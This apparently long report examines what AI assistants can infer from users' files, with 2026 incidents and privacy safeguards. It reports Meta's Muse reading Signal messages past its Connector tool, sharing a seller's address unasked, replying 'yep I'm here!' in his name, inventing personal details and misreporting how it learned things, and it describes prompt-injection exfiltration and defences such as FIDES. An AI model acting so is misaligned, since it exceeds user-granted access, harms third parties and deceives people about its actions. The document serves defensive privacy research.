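*MyPCBench* tests agents as personal assistants on a Linux desktop with 17 simulated web applications, all filled with data about one person. According to Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces results from Carnegie Mellon University, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 62.0% of the 184 tasks perfectly as of 15 July 2026. This suggests that models newer than those in HippoCamp can make good use of a personal computer. But the score measures completed tasks, not correct conclusions about the owner, so it isn't comparable with the 48.3%. The owner is Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*, so a model may know a good deal about him before opening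 any files.

Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University that tests models on the messy records of everyday life. The benchmark has 405 tasks, with an average of about 13 marking criteria each. One of its three categories covers behavioural records and activity trails, which makes it relevant to inferring a person's routines. However, the model receives the material it needs with each task, whereas an assistant has to find it among thousands of files.

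### The missing experiment

None of these benchmarks shows what an assistant could infer from a directory listing alone. HippoCamp agents could read the files' contents, and the researchers rejected questions that an agent could answer just by looking up a file name or metadata. FileGram leaves out daily schedules and includes actions that a listing doesn't show.

The easiest way to fill the gap would be to run HippoCamp again with fewer commands. Its terminal agents have five commands. One lists files, one returns metadata, and the other three return a file's text, an image of it or the original file. Disabling the last three would leave an agent with names, folders and dates. Comparing its answers to the 60 profiling questions with those of an agent with all five commands would show how much the answers depend on file contents. The result would probably underestimate what listings reveal,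 because of the questions the researchers rejected. Sixty questions about three people are also too few for a precise estimate.

Synthetic computers could support a much larger test. Ge and colleagues build each one in stages:

1. A language model expands a short description of a person into a detailed profile.
2. From the profile, it writes rules for the computer, such as when the owner started using it, where downloads go and what file names look like.
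3. It plans a dated list of files and records how they depend on one another. On the financial adviser's computer, for example, the second version of a spreadsheet from July 2025 builds on a first version from February.
4. Only then does it create the folders and fill the files with content.

A listing-only test would need just the first three stages, so it would take few resources to run on many computers. The profile would supply the correct answers. Ge and colleagues have released 100 of their computers, half styled after Windows and half after macOS. The adviser's published profile is almost entirely about work, and the excerpt from the file list gives dates without times, so a researcher would have to add illnesses, relatives, weekly appointments and times of day to these computers. *ProfileFoundry* (2026), a dataset of 100,000 invented adults with relationships and consistent histories,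 might supply some of the missing family details.

The researcher could then generate several versions of the same computer. In one, the owner has cancer. In others, the owner looks after a parent with cancer, works as a cancer nurse, or has no connection with the disease. All the versions should include the misleading dates and other people's files found on real disks. A model would answer the same questions about each computer under five conditions:

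| What the model sees | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Only the owner's age and job | How far it can get with stereotypes |
| Names and folders, with all dates removed, including those in file names | What structure reveals |
| Dates and times, with every name replaced by a code | What timing reveals |
| Names, folders, dates and times | What they reveal together |
| All of these and the files' contents | What reading the files adds |

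The model should be able to answer "cannot tell", and the scoring should count false conclusions as well as correct ones. If only correct conclusions counted, a model that inferred cancer from any "Oncology" folder would score well on patients' computers, and its errors about carers and nurses would not lower its score. The model should also give a probability for each answer. If its probabilities are reliable, about three quarters of the conclusions it rates at 75% will be true.

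The 100 released computers would be enough to detect only a large advantage over random guessing. If half the owners had a particular condition, a model that guessed at random would typically get between 40% and 60% right. With 1,000 computers, it would usually get between 47% and 53% right, so a much smaller advantage would be detectable.

The main weakness of this design is that language models would both write and interpret the clues. A model asked to invent a cancer patient's computer will create folders that models associate with such patients, and another model trained on similar text will recognise them, whereas real patients may keep their medical letters in a folder called "Misc". The experiment could show which clues a model uses and which kinds of owner it confuses, but its results might overstate how accurate models would be on real computers.

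Measuring accuracy on real computers would require volunteers. Dinneen and Frissen have already persuaded 348 people to run a program that scanned their folders. A similar program could run a language model on each volunteer's computer, give it only the listing, and compare the model's conclusions with the volunteer's answers to a private questionnaire. If the program sent back only the scores, the researchers would not need to see the file names.

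## What deployed assistants have read and sent

The agents in HippoCamp and FileGram worked on files that researchers had given them. What a deployed assistant can infer depends on what it can access, which users, journalists, Meta and Apple argued about publicly in the second half of 2026. The disputes concern text messages, notifications, a home address and some file paths. They show that assistants get very broad access, and that the people who grant it often don't understand what they have granted. None includes a documented case of an assistant inferring someone's routine from folder structure.

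### What the products take in

Command-line coding agents start with fairly little information, such as the path of the current folder in Codex or saved notes in Claude Code. Codex provides a folder listing only if the model requests one. What the first listing reveals depends largely on where the user starts the program. In a folder for one project, it shows source code files, while in the user's main folder it shows the names of all the top-level folders, such as "Clinic invoices".

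In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's text messages, summarise them and send replies. Fortune (2026) reports that users must install the plugin themselves and grant several macOS permissions, including Full Disk Access, which lets an app read nearly everything stored on a Mac. OpenAI says ChatGPT does not index the messages or start reading them just because the plugin is on.

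That promise covers what ChatGPT does with messages, but an app that needs Full Disk Access to search messages can also read mail, browsing history and the name and date of almost any file. The user's friends and relatives have no say in whether the user grants this access. One man told Fortune that if he turned the plugin on, the people he messages "will never know that I have a third party inside that application".

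Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, works on phones as well as computers and can contact its user without being asked. It has been downloaded more than 10 million times, according to a Reuters investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026). Meta tells users that they decide which apps to connect and that each agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. The virtual machine is meant to keep users' agents separate from one another, not to keep data on the user's device.

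An assistant built into the operating system may not need to ask the user for permission. Heer (2026) points out in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that Siri and Apple Intelligence in macOS Golden Gate can use an app's data unless the user excludes that app. Other companies' assistants have to get permission first.

Microsoft planned something more ambitious for Windows. In May 2024 it announced Recall, which would record what people did in apps, said in online meetings and looked at on the web, so that they could search it all later. The recordings would be encrypted and stay on the PC. The security writer Schneier, in *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy*, collected some early objections:

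- Recall would save a great deal of information that computers normally don't keep.
- Encryption would be little help if the record was open to anything running under the user's own login.
- In a lawsuit, the other side's lawyers could demand the recordings.

Recall would reveal far more about a person's routine than any folder, because it would hold a dated history of the whole day. Microsoft originally planned to turn it on by default. After the criticism, it postponed the launch, made the feature opt-in and released it in 2025.

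### A file path in a ChatGPT answer

The one dispute about file paths began in July 2026, after an update to ChatGPT's Mac app disrupted a user's chats and projects. When the user asked where the missing projects were, ChatGPT's answer included an exact path on the user's disk. Sohail (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List* that the app did not have Full Disk Access. The user concluded that the app was bypassing macOS's privacy controls and indexing files, including hidden ones, and posted a warning on Reddit.

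Most people who replied disagreed. One explained that any Mac app can see where the user's profile folder is unless it runs in a sandbox, which limits the files a program can reach. macOS has special permissions for certain folders, such as Documents, but not for everything. Another pointed out that OpenAI had replaced the old chat app with one that can run commands such as `ls` on the computer. Sohail largely agreed with them. The article cites ChatGPT's notice that the app can read and edit files in its workspace and may ask for further access, but it includes no response from OpenAI to the complaint.

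The replies are convincing about how macOS works, but they don't show whether the app had built an index. A path in an answer could come from an index or from a command that ran a second earlier. An index could support more inferences because it could put the names and dates from a whole disk in one place, while one command usually lists one folder. Sohail's article does not mention any conclusion that ChatGPT drew about the user from the names.

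The complaint also shows how hard it is to check what an app can reach. The user had sensibly checked the Full Disk Access setting, but macOS does not show all access in its settings. The Mac developer Tsai (2026) quotes an example from Howard Oakley, who writes about how macOS works: if someone picks a protected folder in an app's Open window, the app gains access to that folder, but the Privacy & Security settings do not reflect the change.

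### Did Muse read a journalist's messages?

In late September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read and uploaded private messages from his Mac without his permission. AppleInsider accused Muse of stealing past and present messages (*Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent*, 2026).

Meta denied it. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said Muse can read messages on a Mac only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and a setting in Muse called the Messages Connector. Aten wrote that he had explicitly declined to connect Messages, but found the connection enabled when he later checked Muse's settings.

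Two Mac developers then tested what was technically possible. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to Micro.blog, a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside a sandbox. The code tried to open the database where macOS keeps messages, and macOS blocked it. Reece also tried to have the app read the database by controlling Terminal, which may already have Full Disk Access. macOS displayed a prompt asking the user to allow this, and Reece thinks Aten would have noticed it.

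The other developer, Jeff Johnson, recorded the first launch of Muse on a virtual Mac. *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his finding that Muse can open the right page of System Settings, but only the user can turn on Full Disk Access there. If Muse could read the messages database without that permission, macOS would have a serious and previously unknown flaw. Johnson concluded that Aten must have granted the permission at some point.

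These tests are good evidence about Full Disk Access, but they don't address Aten's other complaint, that the connector was on after he had declined it. Heer takes a follow-up column by Aten to suggest that Aten had turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read messages afterwards. That might mean macOS has a security problem, or that Muse had already copied the messages to Meta's servers, where turning off a permission on the Mac would not delete them.

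When asked how it knew, Muse first said that it had read Aten's notifications. Reece is sure this was a hallucination, a plausible statement that the model made up. So users can't rely on an assistant's own account of how it learned something. The same would apply to an inference. An assistant that concluded its user had cancer might cite a letter that doesn't exist, much as GPT-5.2 invented a health journal in HippoCamp.

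It seems most likely, as Tsai suggests, that Muse asked for Full Disk Access and Aten either forgot granting it or did not understand what it meant. Many people could make that mistake. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, compares the Mac with the iPhone, where an app can't read a user's email or encrypted messages even if the user agrees to everything it requests. Someone used to the iPhone may agree just as readily on a Mac, where doing so gives the app access to almost the whole disk.

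### Signal messages and strangers' bank balances

Meta's own employees had similar surprises. Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour by Muse. In one, an employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She had not connected Signal to Muse and did not remember being asked about it. A colleague found that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to read notifications, which often show the text of messages.

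Reuters then worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to see whether they could reproduce this. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device:

| Device | Result |
|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications |
| Apple laptop | Muse read them with macOS's accessibility and screenshot tools |
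| iPhone | The request failed |

In the two successful tests, Muse bypassed Meta's Connector tool, which is meant to let users choose which apps Muse can use. Signal's encryption didn't stop Muse from reading messages, because it protects them only while they travel between devices, not once they appear on a screen. The testers told Muse to read the messages, so the results show that Muse can read them in these ways, but not how often it does so unprompted.

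The laptop result is also relevant to Aten's case. Johnson's argument is about the messages database, but an assistant that reads the screen doesn't need the database. Reading the screen requires other permissions, though, and would be a slow way to collect years of old messages.

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. The employee wrote that she definitely had not given Muse access to other apps. Both could be right if she accepted a request about notifications during setup without realising that it covered her sister's Signal messages.

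The reminder is also the closest thing to an inference in any of these cases, because Muse treated the message as one she still had to answer. Muse relied on the content of a message, though, not on names, folders or dates.

Other posts described information that seemed to belong to someone else. One employee used Muse to get weather and tide reports for fishing. Muse added, unprompted, that he had $2,722.58 at one bank and $5,899.57 at another. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures were another customer's. Other employees received messages about childcare they had not requested and orders they had not placed.

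Reuters could not establish whether Muse was leaking real data or inventing it. Roberts told Reuters that many of the messages were hallucinations and that Meta had already dealt with them. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's AI team told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to be making up messages in response, often about uncomfortable subjects such as money and safety.

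If that is right, Muse confidently stated false personal details but did not expose anyone's bank balance. The same kind of prompt could lead an assistant with access to files to overinterpret them. A model that must say something personal, and can see only a folder called "Oncology", may well say something about cancer.

These posts can't show how common such problems are. Many came from a group that Meta set up for reporting faults, and two dozen is very few compared with 10 million downloads. However, most users have no internal group where they can report faults.

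### A buyer at the door

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which retells the *Guardian*'s report, describes the case that most directly affected someone outside the conversation. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had listed a second-hand keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. When a buyer named Usman asked about it, Muse answered at once, agreed a price and sent him Robb's address. Usman arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. Muse replied, "yep I'm here!", but Robb was not at home and knew nothing about the sale. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse sent him an apology in Robb's name.

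Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but told the *Guardian* that he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he had a standing setting that let Muse deal with Marketplace messages, though he expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Muse later wrote that it had never asked for his consent.

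Robb had typed in the address, so Muse did not have to infer it. Sellers often give buyers their address, but normally after the two have agreed to a visit. The problem was that Muse shared it without that condition, known in contextual integrity as a transmission principle.

Muse told Usman that Robb was at home when he wasn't. An assistant that had worked out Robb's routine from his files could have answered more accurately, but it would then have been telling a stranger when the apartment was empty.

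### Apple tightens Full Disk Access

On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant. Its statement, which Gruber reproduces, gives three main reasons. First, Apple had designed the permission so that backup apps could work properly, but some developers were using it in ways that exposed people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without those people fully understanding this. Second, access to messages also affects the other people in the conversation. Third, the risks will grow as AI agents become more capable and act more independently. Apple named no products, but Gruber and Heer took the statement as a response to Muse.

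Many Mac developers and commentators were worried, and their most common objection was that plenty of apps other than backup programs need the permission. Tsai's spam filter, for example, needs to read the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history, and macOS offered no way to request mail alone. Tsai argued that a more frightening warning would not solve this. People install an assistant like Muse because they want it to find things in their mail or messages, and Apple was making them share everything and then discouraging them from doing so. Users also cannot see what an app did with its access.

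Heer argued that Apple would surely exempt Siri from the new requests, which would put other companies' assistants at a further disadvantage. Heer doubted that this was Apple's motive, but thought lawmakers, not the platform's owner, should set such rules. Gruber feared losing tools that expert users depend on, but had more sympathy for Apple. Gruber estimated that there are about 150 million Mac users, most of whom can't be expected to know what Full Disk Access means.

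The details came on 16 November, in a test version of macOS 27.3. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default choice is now to pick specific folders. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes what someone has to do to grant full access instead:

1. Click a button labelled "Bypass System Protections".
2. Click a separate red OK button for each type of data the app could reach.
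3. Click "Turn On Full Disk Access", which does not work until then.
4. Enter a password and confirm the change.

*Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reports that one of the warnings tells users the app may be able to browse the web as them, including their bank and medical accounts. Heer thought the warnings made the apps look like malware, but considered the change an improvement overall because people can now choose folders.

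Apple also split the permission that lets one app control others. According to a summary quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), Accessibility is now meant only for tools that help people with disabilities, and other apps must use a new permission called System and App Protection Override. With it, a user can let an assistant control Mail but not Messages. Muse relied on accessibility tools to reach Signal on the Apple laptop, so the change affects that route.

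Several of the critics were relieved. Gruber thought the new design gave users more control, and Viticci (2026) titled an article *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*. Tsai was less satisfied. An app still can't specify which folders it needs or check which ones it can access, so it must send users to System Settings with written instructions. If users don't know which folders to choose, Apple advises them to ask the app's developer. Users also can't let an app read files without letting it change them.

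Letting people choose which folders an assistant can open should limit what it can combine. An assistant that can open only "Taxes" won't see the clinic invoices stored next to it. But it can still see all the names and dates inside "Taxes", and people will choose badly if they can't foresee what those reveal. The study by Wang and colleagues suggests that people often can't foresee this.

The new controls were still in testing as of 4 December 2026, according to *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* (Bonnett, 2026). They apply only to new requests and leave existing permissions in place, so anyone who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September will still have to turn it off themselves.

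## Limiting what an assistant can see, send and keep

Apple's new folder choices are one of several ways to stop an assistant from learning more about someone than a task requires. Some safeguards remove information before it reaches the model. Others give the model nearly everything but limit where the information can go or how long anyone can keep it. The table shows what the model still receives under each safeguard.

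| Safeguard | Names | Dates | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to one chosen folder | In that folder | In that folder | In that folder |
| A block on opening certain files | All | All | Other files only |
| Codes in place of names | None | All | All |
| Dates rounded to the month | All | Month only | All |
| Rewritten text | All | All | Some |
| A model on the user's own device | All | All | All |
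| Short retention | All | All | All |
| Information-flow control | All | All | Most |

### Choosing folders and blocking files

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls an access limit, such as sharing only the "Taxes" folder, a "gate" because it only allows or denies an agent's use of something. Once the assistant has access, nothing limits what it concludes. A database can hide one column, such as salaries, but files usually have no such rules, so an agent can read all of any file it can open, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out. In their comparison of safeguards, access control does not address inference or the combining of harmless records.

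An assistant that can see only certain folders will miss misfiled documents. If last year's tax return is still in "Downloads", an assistant limited to "Taxes" will not find it. Sharing a larger folder can fix this, but it gives up much of the protection.

A sandbox enforces the limit from outside the model. The operating system blocks access to anything outside the permitted folders, whatever command the model requests. A sandbox can also restrict which network addresses the assistant can reach, so that an instruction hidden in a document can't make the assistant send files to an attacker's server. But if the model runs on a provider's servers, the sandbox has to allow that connection, and file names and text still go to the provider.

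Blocking an assistant from opening files often leaves their names visible. On Mac and Linux computers, a folder holds the list of names inside it, and permission to read that list is separate from permission to open each file. An assistant that is allowed to list `Health/Oncology` but not to open anything there can still learn that it contains `scan_001.pdf`, last changed at 21:38 on 14 October. A password on the document doesn't hide these details either. Blocking the assistant from listing `Oncology` still doesn't hide that folder's name, because it appears in the list for `Health`. To hide it, the software has to leave the name out of that list or the user has to move the folder elsewhere.

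Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* reports that Apple now requires developers to disclose when an app shares personal data with another company's AI, and to get explicit permission first. The rule doesn't remove evidence about people from the data that apps share. It's also unclear how Apple will enforce it, partly because "AI" covers so many technologies. The rule is part of Apple's App Store guidelines, so it doesn't cover Mac apps that people download from a developer's own website.

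### Finding sensitive files automatically

Few people will sort through thousands of files to decide which ones an assistant should not see. In *Helping Users Automatically Find and Manage Sensitive, Expendable Files in Cloud Storage*, Khan, Tran and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could find the sensitive ones for them. They first interviewed 17 people about what makes a file sensitive. Some answers were predictable, such as passports, tax documents and intimate photos. Others depended on how an outsider might misread a file. One participant in the military had an innocent photo of soldiers at a cemetery and did not want people to associate it with death.

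The researchers then showed 108 long-term users of Google Drive or Dropbox a selection of their own files. For each file, participants rated how risky it would be if someone opened it without their consent. They also chose whether to keep the file as it was, delete it or protect it with an extra security step. This produced 3,525 labelled files. Participants called only 14% of them sensitive, but 78% of participants had at least one sensitive file.

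The resulting program, Aletheia, used all three layers of evidence: keywords in file names, details such as size, sharing and last-change date, and the content of documents and images. It first predicted whether the owner would find a file sensitive and useful, then used both predictions to guess the owner's decision. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "keep". But its accuracy varied by decision:

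| What the owner wanted | Aletheia agreed | Its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as is | 91% | Delete (9%) |
| Delete | 75% | Keep (25%) |
| Protect | 37% | Keep (56%), delete (7%) |

As a filter for an assistant, Aletheia would have failed to protect more than half of the files that their owners wanted to protect. It had few examples of such files to learn from, since owners chose "protect" for only 8% of files.

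Filtering by name alone would work worse. When Khan and colleagues picked files with words like "passport" or "tax" in their names, the owners rated only 25% as sensitive, so such a filter would hide three harmless files for every sensitive one. It would also miss a sensitive file called `scan_001.pdf`. Searching for set patterns such as card numbers was not enough either. Aletheia scored 0.68 with all its evidence and 0.40 with only the output of Google's tool for detecting such identifiers, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding sensitive documents without false alarms.

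People's wishes also change. Eight months later, 16 participants looked again at some of their files. Of the 24 files they had earlier chosen to protect, they still wanted to protect about half and now wanted to delete most of the rest.

A program trained on owners' opinions can also learn to ignore risks to other people, because owners may not mind exposing them. Aletheia, for example, flagged the CV of a participant's former partner. The participant thought it might be slightly sensitive to the ex, "but not really", and the study counted the warning as a mistake.

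The detector also has to read the files. Aletheia used Google's online services to analyse documents and images, which would be a poor way to keep files away from an AI company. It also assesses each file separately, so it could miss that the twelve physiotherapy recordings together show when someone is busy, even if none looks sensitive on its own.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes AURA, a newer system that finds revealing passages in a text by trying to identify the person it describes. A model searches the web for identifying details and marks the risky passages, which someone can then review by hand. This can catch an unusual combination of facts that no keyword list includes. But the search queries may themselves reveal those facts, and Li, Wen and Li tested AURA on interviews, not on a disk full of files.

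### Changing names and dates

Instead of hiding files, software on the computer can alter the listing before it reaches the model. Here are the last three recordings from the invented listing, first as they are, then with codes for names, then with dates rounded to the month:

```
2026-11-18 11:01   Health/Physio/2026-11-18.m4a
2026-11-24 10:56   Health/Physio/2026-11-24.m4a
2026-12-01 10:57   Health/Physio/2026-12-01.m4a

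2026-11-18 11:01   D4/D9/F31.m4a
2026-11-24 10:56   D4/D9/F32.m4a
2026-12-01 10:57   D4/D9/F33.m4a

2026-11            Health/Physio/2026-11-a.m4a
2026-11            Health/Physio/2026-11-b.m4a
2026-12            Health/Physio/2026-12-a.m4a
```

The codes hide the physiotherapy but not the routine. Ten of the twelve recordings still fall on a Tuesday, far too many for coincidence, so anyone can infer when the owner is busy as easily as before. The assistant, however, can no longer answer "find my physio recordings" unless local software also translates the request into codes. A simple table can turn "physio" into D9, but it won't recognise "the recordings about my bad knee", and people use language models largely because they can interpret phrases like that.

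Rounding has the opposite effect, because the model can see that these are physiotherapy recordings but not that they fall on Tuesdays at about eleven. Some of the pattern is still visible in the monthly counts. Five recordings in September, two in October and four in November suggest roughly weekly sessions with a break in October. "Find Tuesday's recording" now fails, because nothing in the listing shows which file it is. Rounding the last-change times achieves nothing unless the software also rounds the dates in file names.

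The software could instead move the dates rather than round them. If it moves every date forward by three days, the Tuesdays become Fridays and the weekly pattern remains. If it moves each date by a separate random amount of up to three days either way, every weekday becomes equally likely. But the assistant may then open the wrong recording without expressing any doubt, which is worse than reporting that it can't tell which recording is right.

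A better compromise may be a tool that handles narrow requests. For example, the model requests the recording from Tuesday 1 December, and software on the computer finds it and sends back only that file's name. The model sees one date instead of twelve. It could still rebuild the series by requesting every week's recording, so the tool would need to limit such requests.

Experience with other data suggests that replacing names with codes may not hide people's identities. Netflix released film ratings with its subscribers' names removed, and researchers showed that a few known ratings could be enough to find a person's record. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated this with AI agents. In the version of the test with the least information, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. These studies concern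 people's identities rather than their routines, but in both cases the patterns remain in the data after names are removed.

### Rewriting the text

The usual way to protect the content of files is to delete names, numbers and addresses. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, argue that counting how many of these a tool finds is a poor test. In their example, someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. Deleting either statement removes half of the clues, but the other still gives the writer's age. A better test is whether a capable model can still infer the information that was meant to be removed.

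The paper also turns the test into a method for removing revealing details from text. One model infers what it can from the text, and a second rewrites the passages that revealed those facts. They repeat this until the first model can infer nothing more or they reach a set limit. Three rounds reduced the accuracy of the inferences from 66.3% to 45.3%.

The weakness is that a powerful model usually runs on someone else's servers, so the private text has to leave the computer before it is anonymous. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a model small enough for a personal device to play both parts. They tested it on invented online comments, including a harder set in which the personal details were more deeply embedded in the context. Another model, GLM-5, tried to infer eight facts, such as age and occupation, and rated how much of the meaning survived:

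| Method | Facts inferred | Facts inferred (harder set) | Meaning kept, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's redaction tool | 61.0% | 73.4% | 0.94 |
| Repeated rewriting by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 45.4% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 37.9% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 33.2% | 0.42 |

The last column is for the ordinary comments. Redaction barely helped. GRASP removed the most information, but at its most private setting, the text also lost more than half of its meaning, as rated by GLM-5. That may be acceptable for an online comment, but not for a letter that an assistant needs in order to fill in a form.

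Speed is another limitation. A plain rewrite took 0.64 seconds per comment, but a full round that also checked what a model could still infer took 13.8 seconds. At that rate, one round for the roughly 2,000 documents in a typical personal collection would take nearly eight hours, even if every document were as short as a comment. GRASP also covers only the eight facts it was trained to hide. It was not tested on health information and would have to be retrained to protect it.

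Training rewarded one variant only when the attacking model guessed wrong, so the variant learned to disguise clues instead of deleting them. The disguises did not fool a stronger model. A misleading folder name might likewise fool current assistants but not later, stronger ones.

Deleting names protects people particularly poorly when the attacker can search the web. Li and colleagues used 53 real interviews whose speakers they already knew an AI agent could identify. After a standard tool removed the names, three agents each identified between 26 and 40 of the speakers. After AURA rewrote the interviews, the agents each identified between zero and seven, but the rewriting also removed about a quarter of the useful detail.

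Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, could score such attacks more reliably because they based 822 invented interviews on real people whose identities they knew. When they masked the names in a sample of interviews that agents could identify, at least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the agents' average accuracy, though several agents treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Telling the agents to respect privacy reduced correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it, so the name would still be in the record of the session.

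An assistant on someone's own computer can normally identify its user, so hiding the user's identity matters less there. Rewriting is more useful for documents that will leave the computer and for protecting other people named in the user's documents. Some values need no rewriting. For example, if a form requires a policy number, the model can write a placeholder and local software can insert the number afterwards.

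### Processing on the device or on private servers

A model that runs on the user's own computer can still read every name, date and page and draw the same conclusions. But the provider receives nothing, so it has nothing to hand over to a court or lose to a hacker. Running the model locally doesn't reduce the risk from a relative who shares the login, a thief who takes the laptop or anyone the assistant writes to.

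The main drawback is that the best models are too large to run on a personal computer. A less able model may infer less about its user, as the smallest ones did in the early Reddit experiments, but it is also likely to be worse at tasks such as finding a tax return. The difference is smaller for narrow jobs. AURA kept slightly more useful detail with two mid-sized models that anyone can download than with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at similar levels of privacy. However, the researchers ran those models through an online service, and a typical laptop would struggle to run them.

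Verifiable private servers are meant to offer larger models without requiring users to trust the company that runs them. Lahjouji and Colaco describe designs that handle documents inside a hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the server's operator can't read. In general it works like this:

1. The processor produces a signed statement of exactly which program is running in the enclave.
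2. The user's device compares the statement with a list of approved programs.
3. If they match, the device sends the files in a form that only the enclave can decrypt.
4. The program returns its answer and, if its designers wrote it that way, keeps no copy.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some Apple Intelligence requests, also has the device check the server's software before sending anything. The user still has to trust the maker of the processor and whoever inspected the program. Like processing on the device, this approach protects files from the people who run the servers, but it doesn't stop the assistant from putting an inferred fact in an email.

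#### What encrypted traffic reveals

Using any remote server, private or not, means sending data over a connection that someone else may be able to watch. Encryption hides the content of messages but not their size or timing. In October 2025, *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* showed how much size and timing can reveal. For example, an agent that searches the web produces one burst of data while it retrieves pages and another while it summarises them. An agent that creates an image sends a description, waits, then sends a large file.

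The researchers trained a program called AgentPrint on such patterns. It recognised which of five things an agent was doing 94.1% of the time, and which of 50 agents someone was using 86.7% of the time. They then used the agents a person used to guess that person's occupation from 12 broad categories. For simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, the right category was among the program's top three guesses 73.9% of the time. For simulated users across all 923 occupations the figure was 58.9%, and for 49 real people it was 69.1%. Three random guesses would include the right category 25% of the time if the categories were equally common.

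The figure for real people is based on which agents they preferred to use, so it doesn't show that anyone identified their jobs by watching their connections. The method also depends on people using specialised agents, such as one for diagnosing diseases. An observer can infer less about someone who does everything with one general assistant, but can still record when each session starts and ends. Over a few months, those times form a record much like the dates on files. A provider could disguise the patterns by padding messages and adding delays, but this would make the assistant slower and use more data. A model that runs entirely on the device creates no such traffic.

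### Keeping less, and deleting what remains

Short retention limits how long a transcript can do harm, but it doesn't change which files the assistant can see. If a provider deletes a file listing after 30 days, nobody can analyse it five years later with a better model. The user can no longer return to the old session, though. The protection also has exceptions, such as when a court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations its users had deleted.

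Deleting a transcript or folder doesn't delete what the assistant learned from it. If the assistant has saved the note "user is being treated for cancer" and the user later removes the Oncology folder, the note remains, along with anything the assistant based on it, such as a summary of the user's year. Lahjouji and Colaco found no mechanism in the research they surveyed that deletes or revokes data already written to an agent's memory. They argue that proper deletion, which they list as an open problem, has to reach temporary copies and everything derived from the original.

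A user who can see a note can often delete it by hand. Finding every related note would be easier if each one listed the files it came from. But an assistant that still has access to the disk may infer the deleted fact again from other evidence, as GraphProfiler usually did after researchers deleted the Reddit comments it had cited. To prevent this, the assistant would have to keep a record of what not to infer, and that record would include the fact the user wanted it to forget.

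### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control lets an assistant read private data but restricts where the data can go next. Each piece of data has a label, and a program checks the labels before the assistant sends anything out. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Microsoft's FIDES. The simplest labels are "public" and "secret", but a more useful label lists the people who may read the data.

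Take the user whose assistant reads a therapy invoice and later writes to a manager about meeting times. With labels, the sequence would be:

1. The user, or a standing rule, gives the "Clinic invoices" folder the label {user, insurer} and the work calendar the label {user, manager}.
2. The assistant opens an invoice. The text enters the prompt with the label {user, insurer}.
3. The assistant opens the calendar. The prompt now contains both, so its label shrinks to the readers they have in common, {user}.
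4. The model drafts an email to the manager. The draft gets the label {user} too, because the software can't tell which parts of the prompt the model used.
5. The assistant tries to send the email. The manager is not on the label, so the software blocks it or asks the user.

An ordinary program does the checking, so an instruction hidden in a document can't cause it to make an exception. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt-injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. With the rules enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when using GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. The tests measured whether attackers could hijack an agent, for instance to steal data, but not whether anyone could infer something about the user.

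The example also shows the main cost. After step 3, the assistant can't write to the manager about anything, including lunch. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the label on an agent's prompt can quickly become too restrictive, and *APPA* (2026) that reading confidential data can permanently disable tools the agent needs later. There are several ways around this:

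- FIDES can store a file's text under a short name, such as `x1`. The model can attach `x1` to a message for the insurer without reading it.
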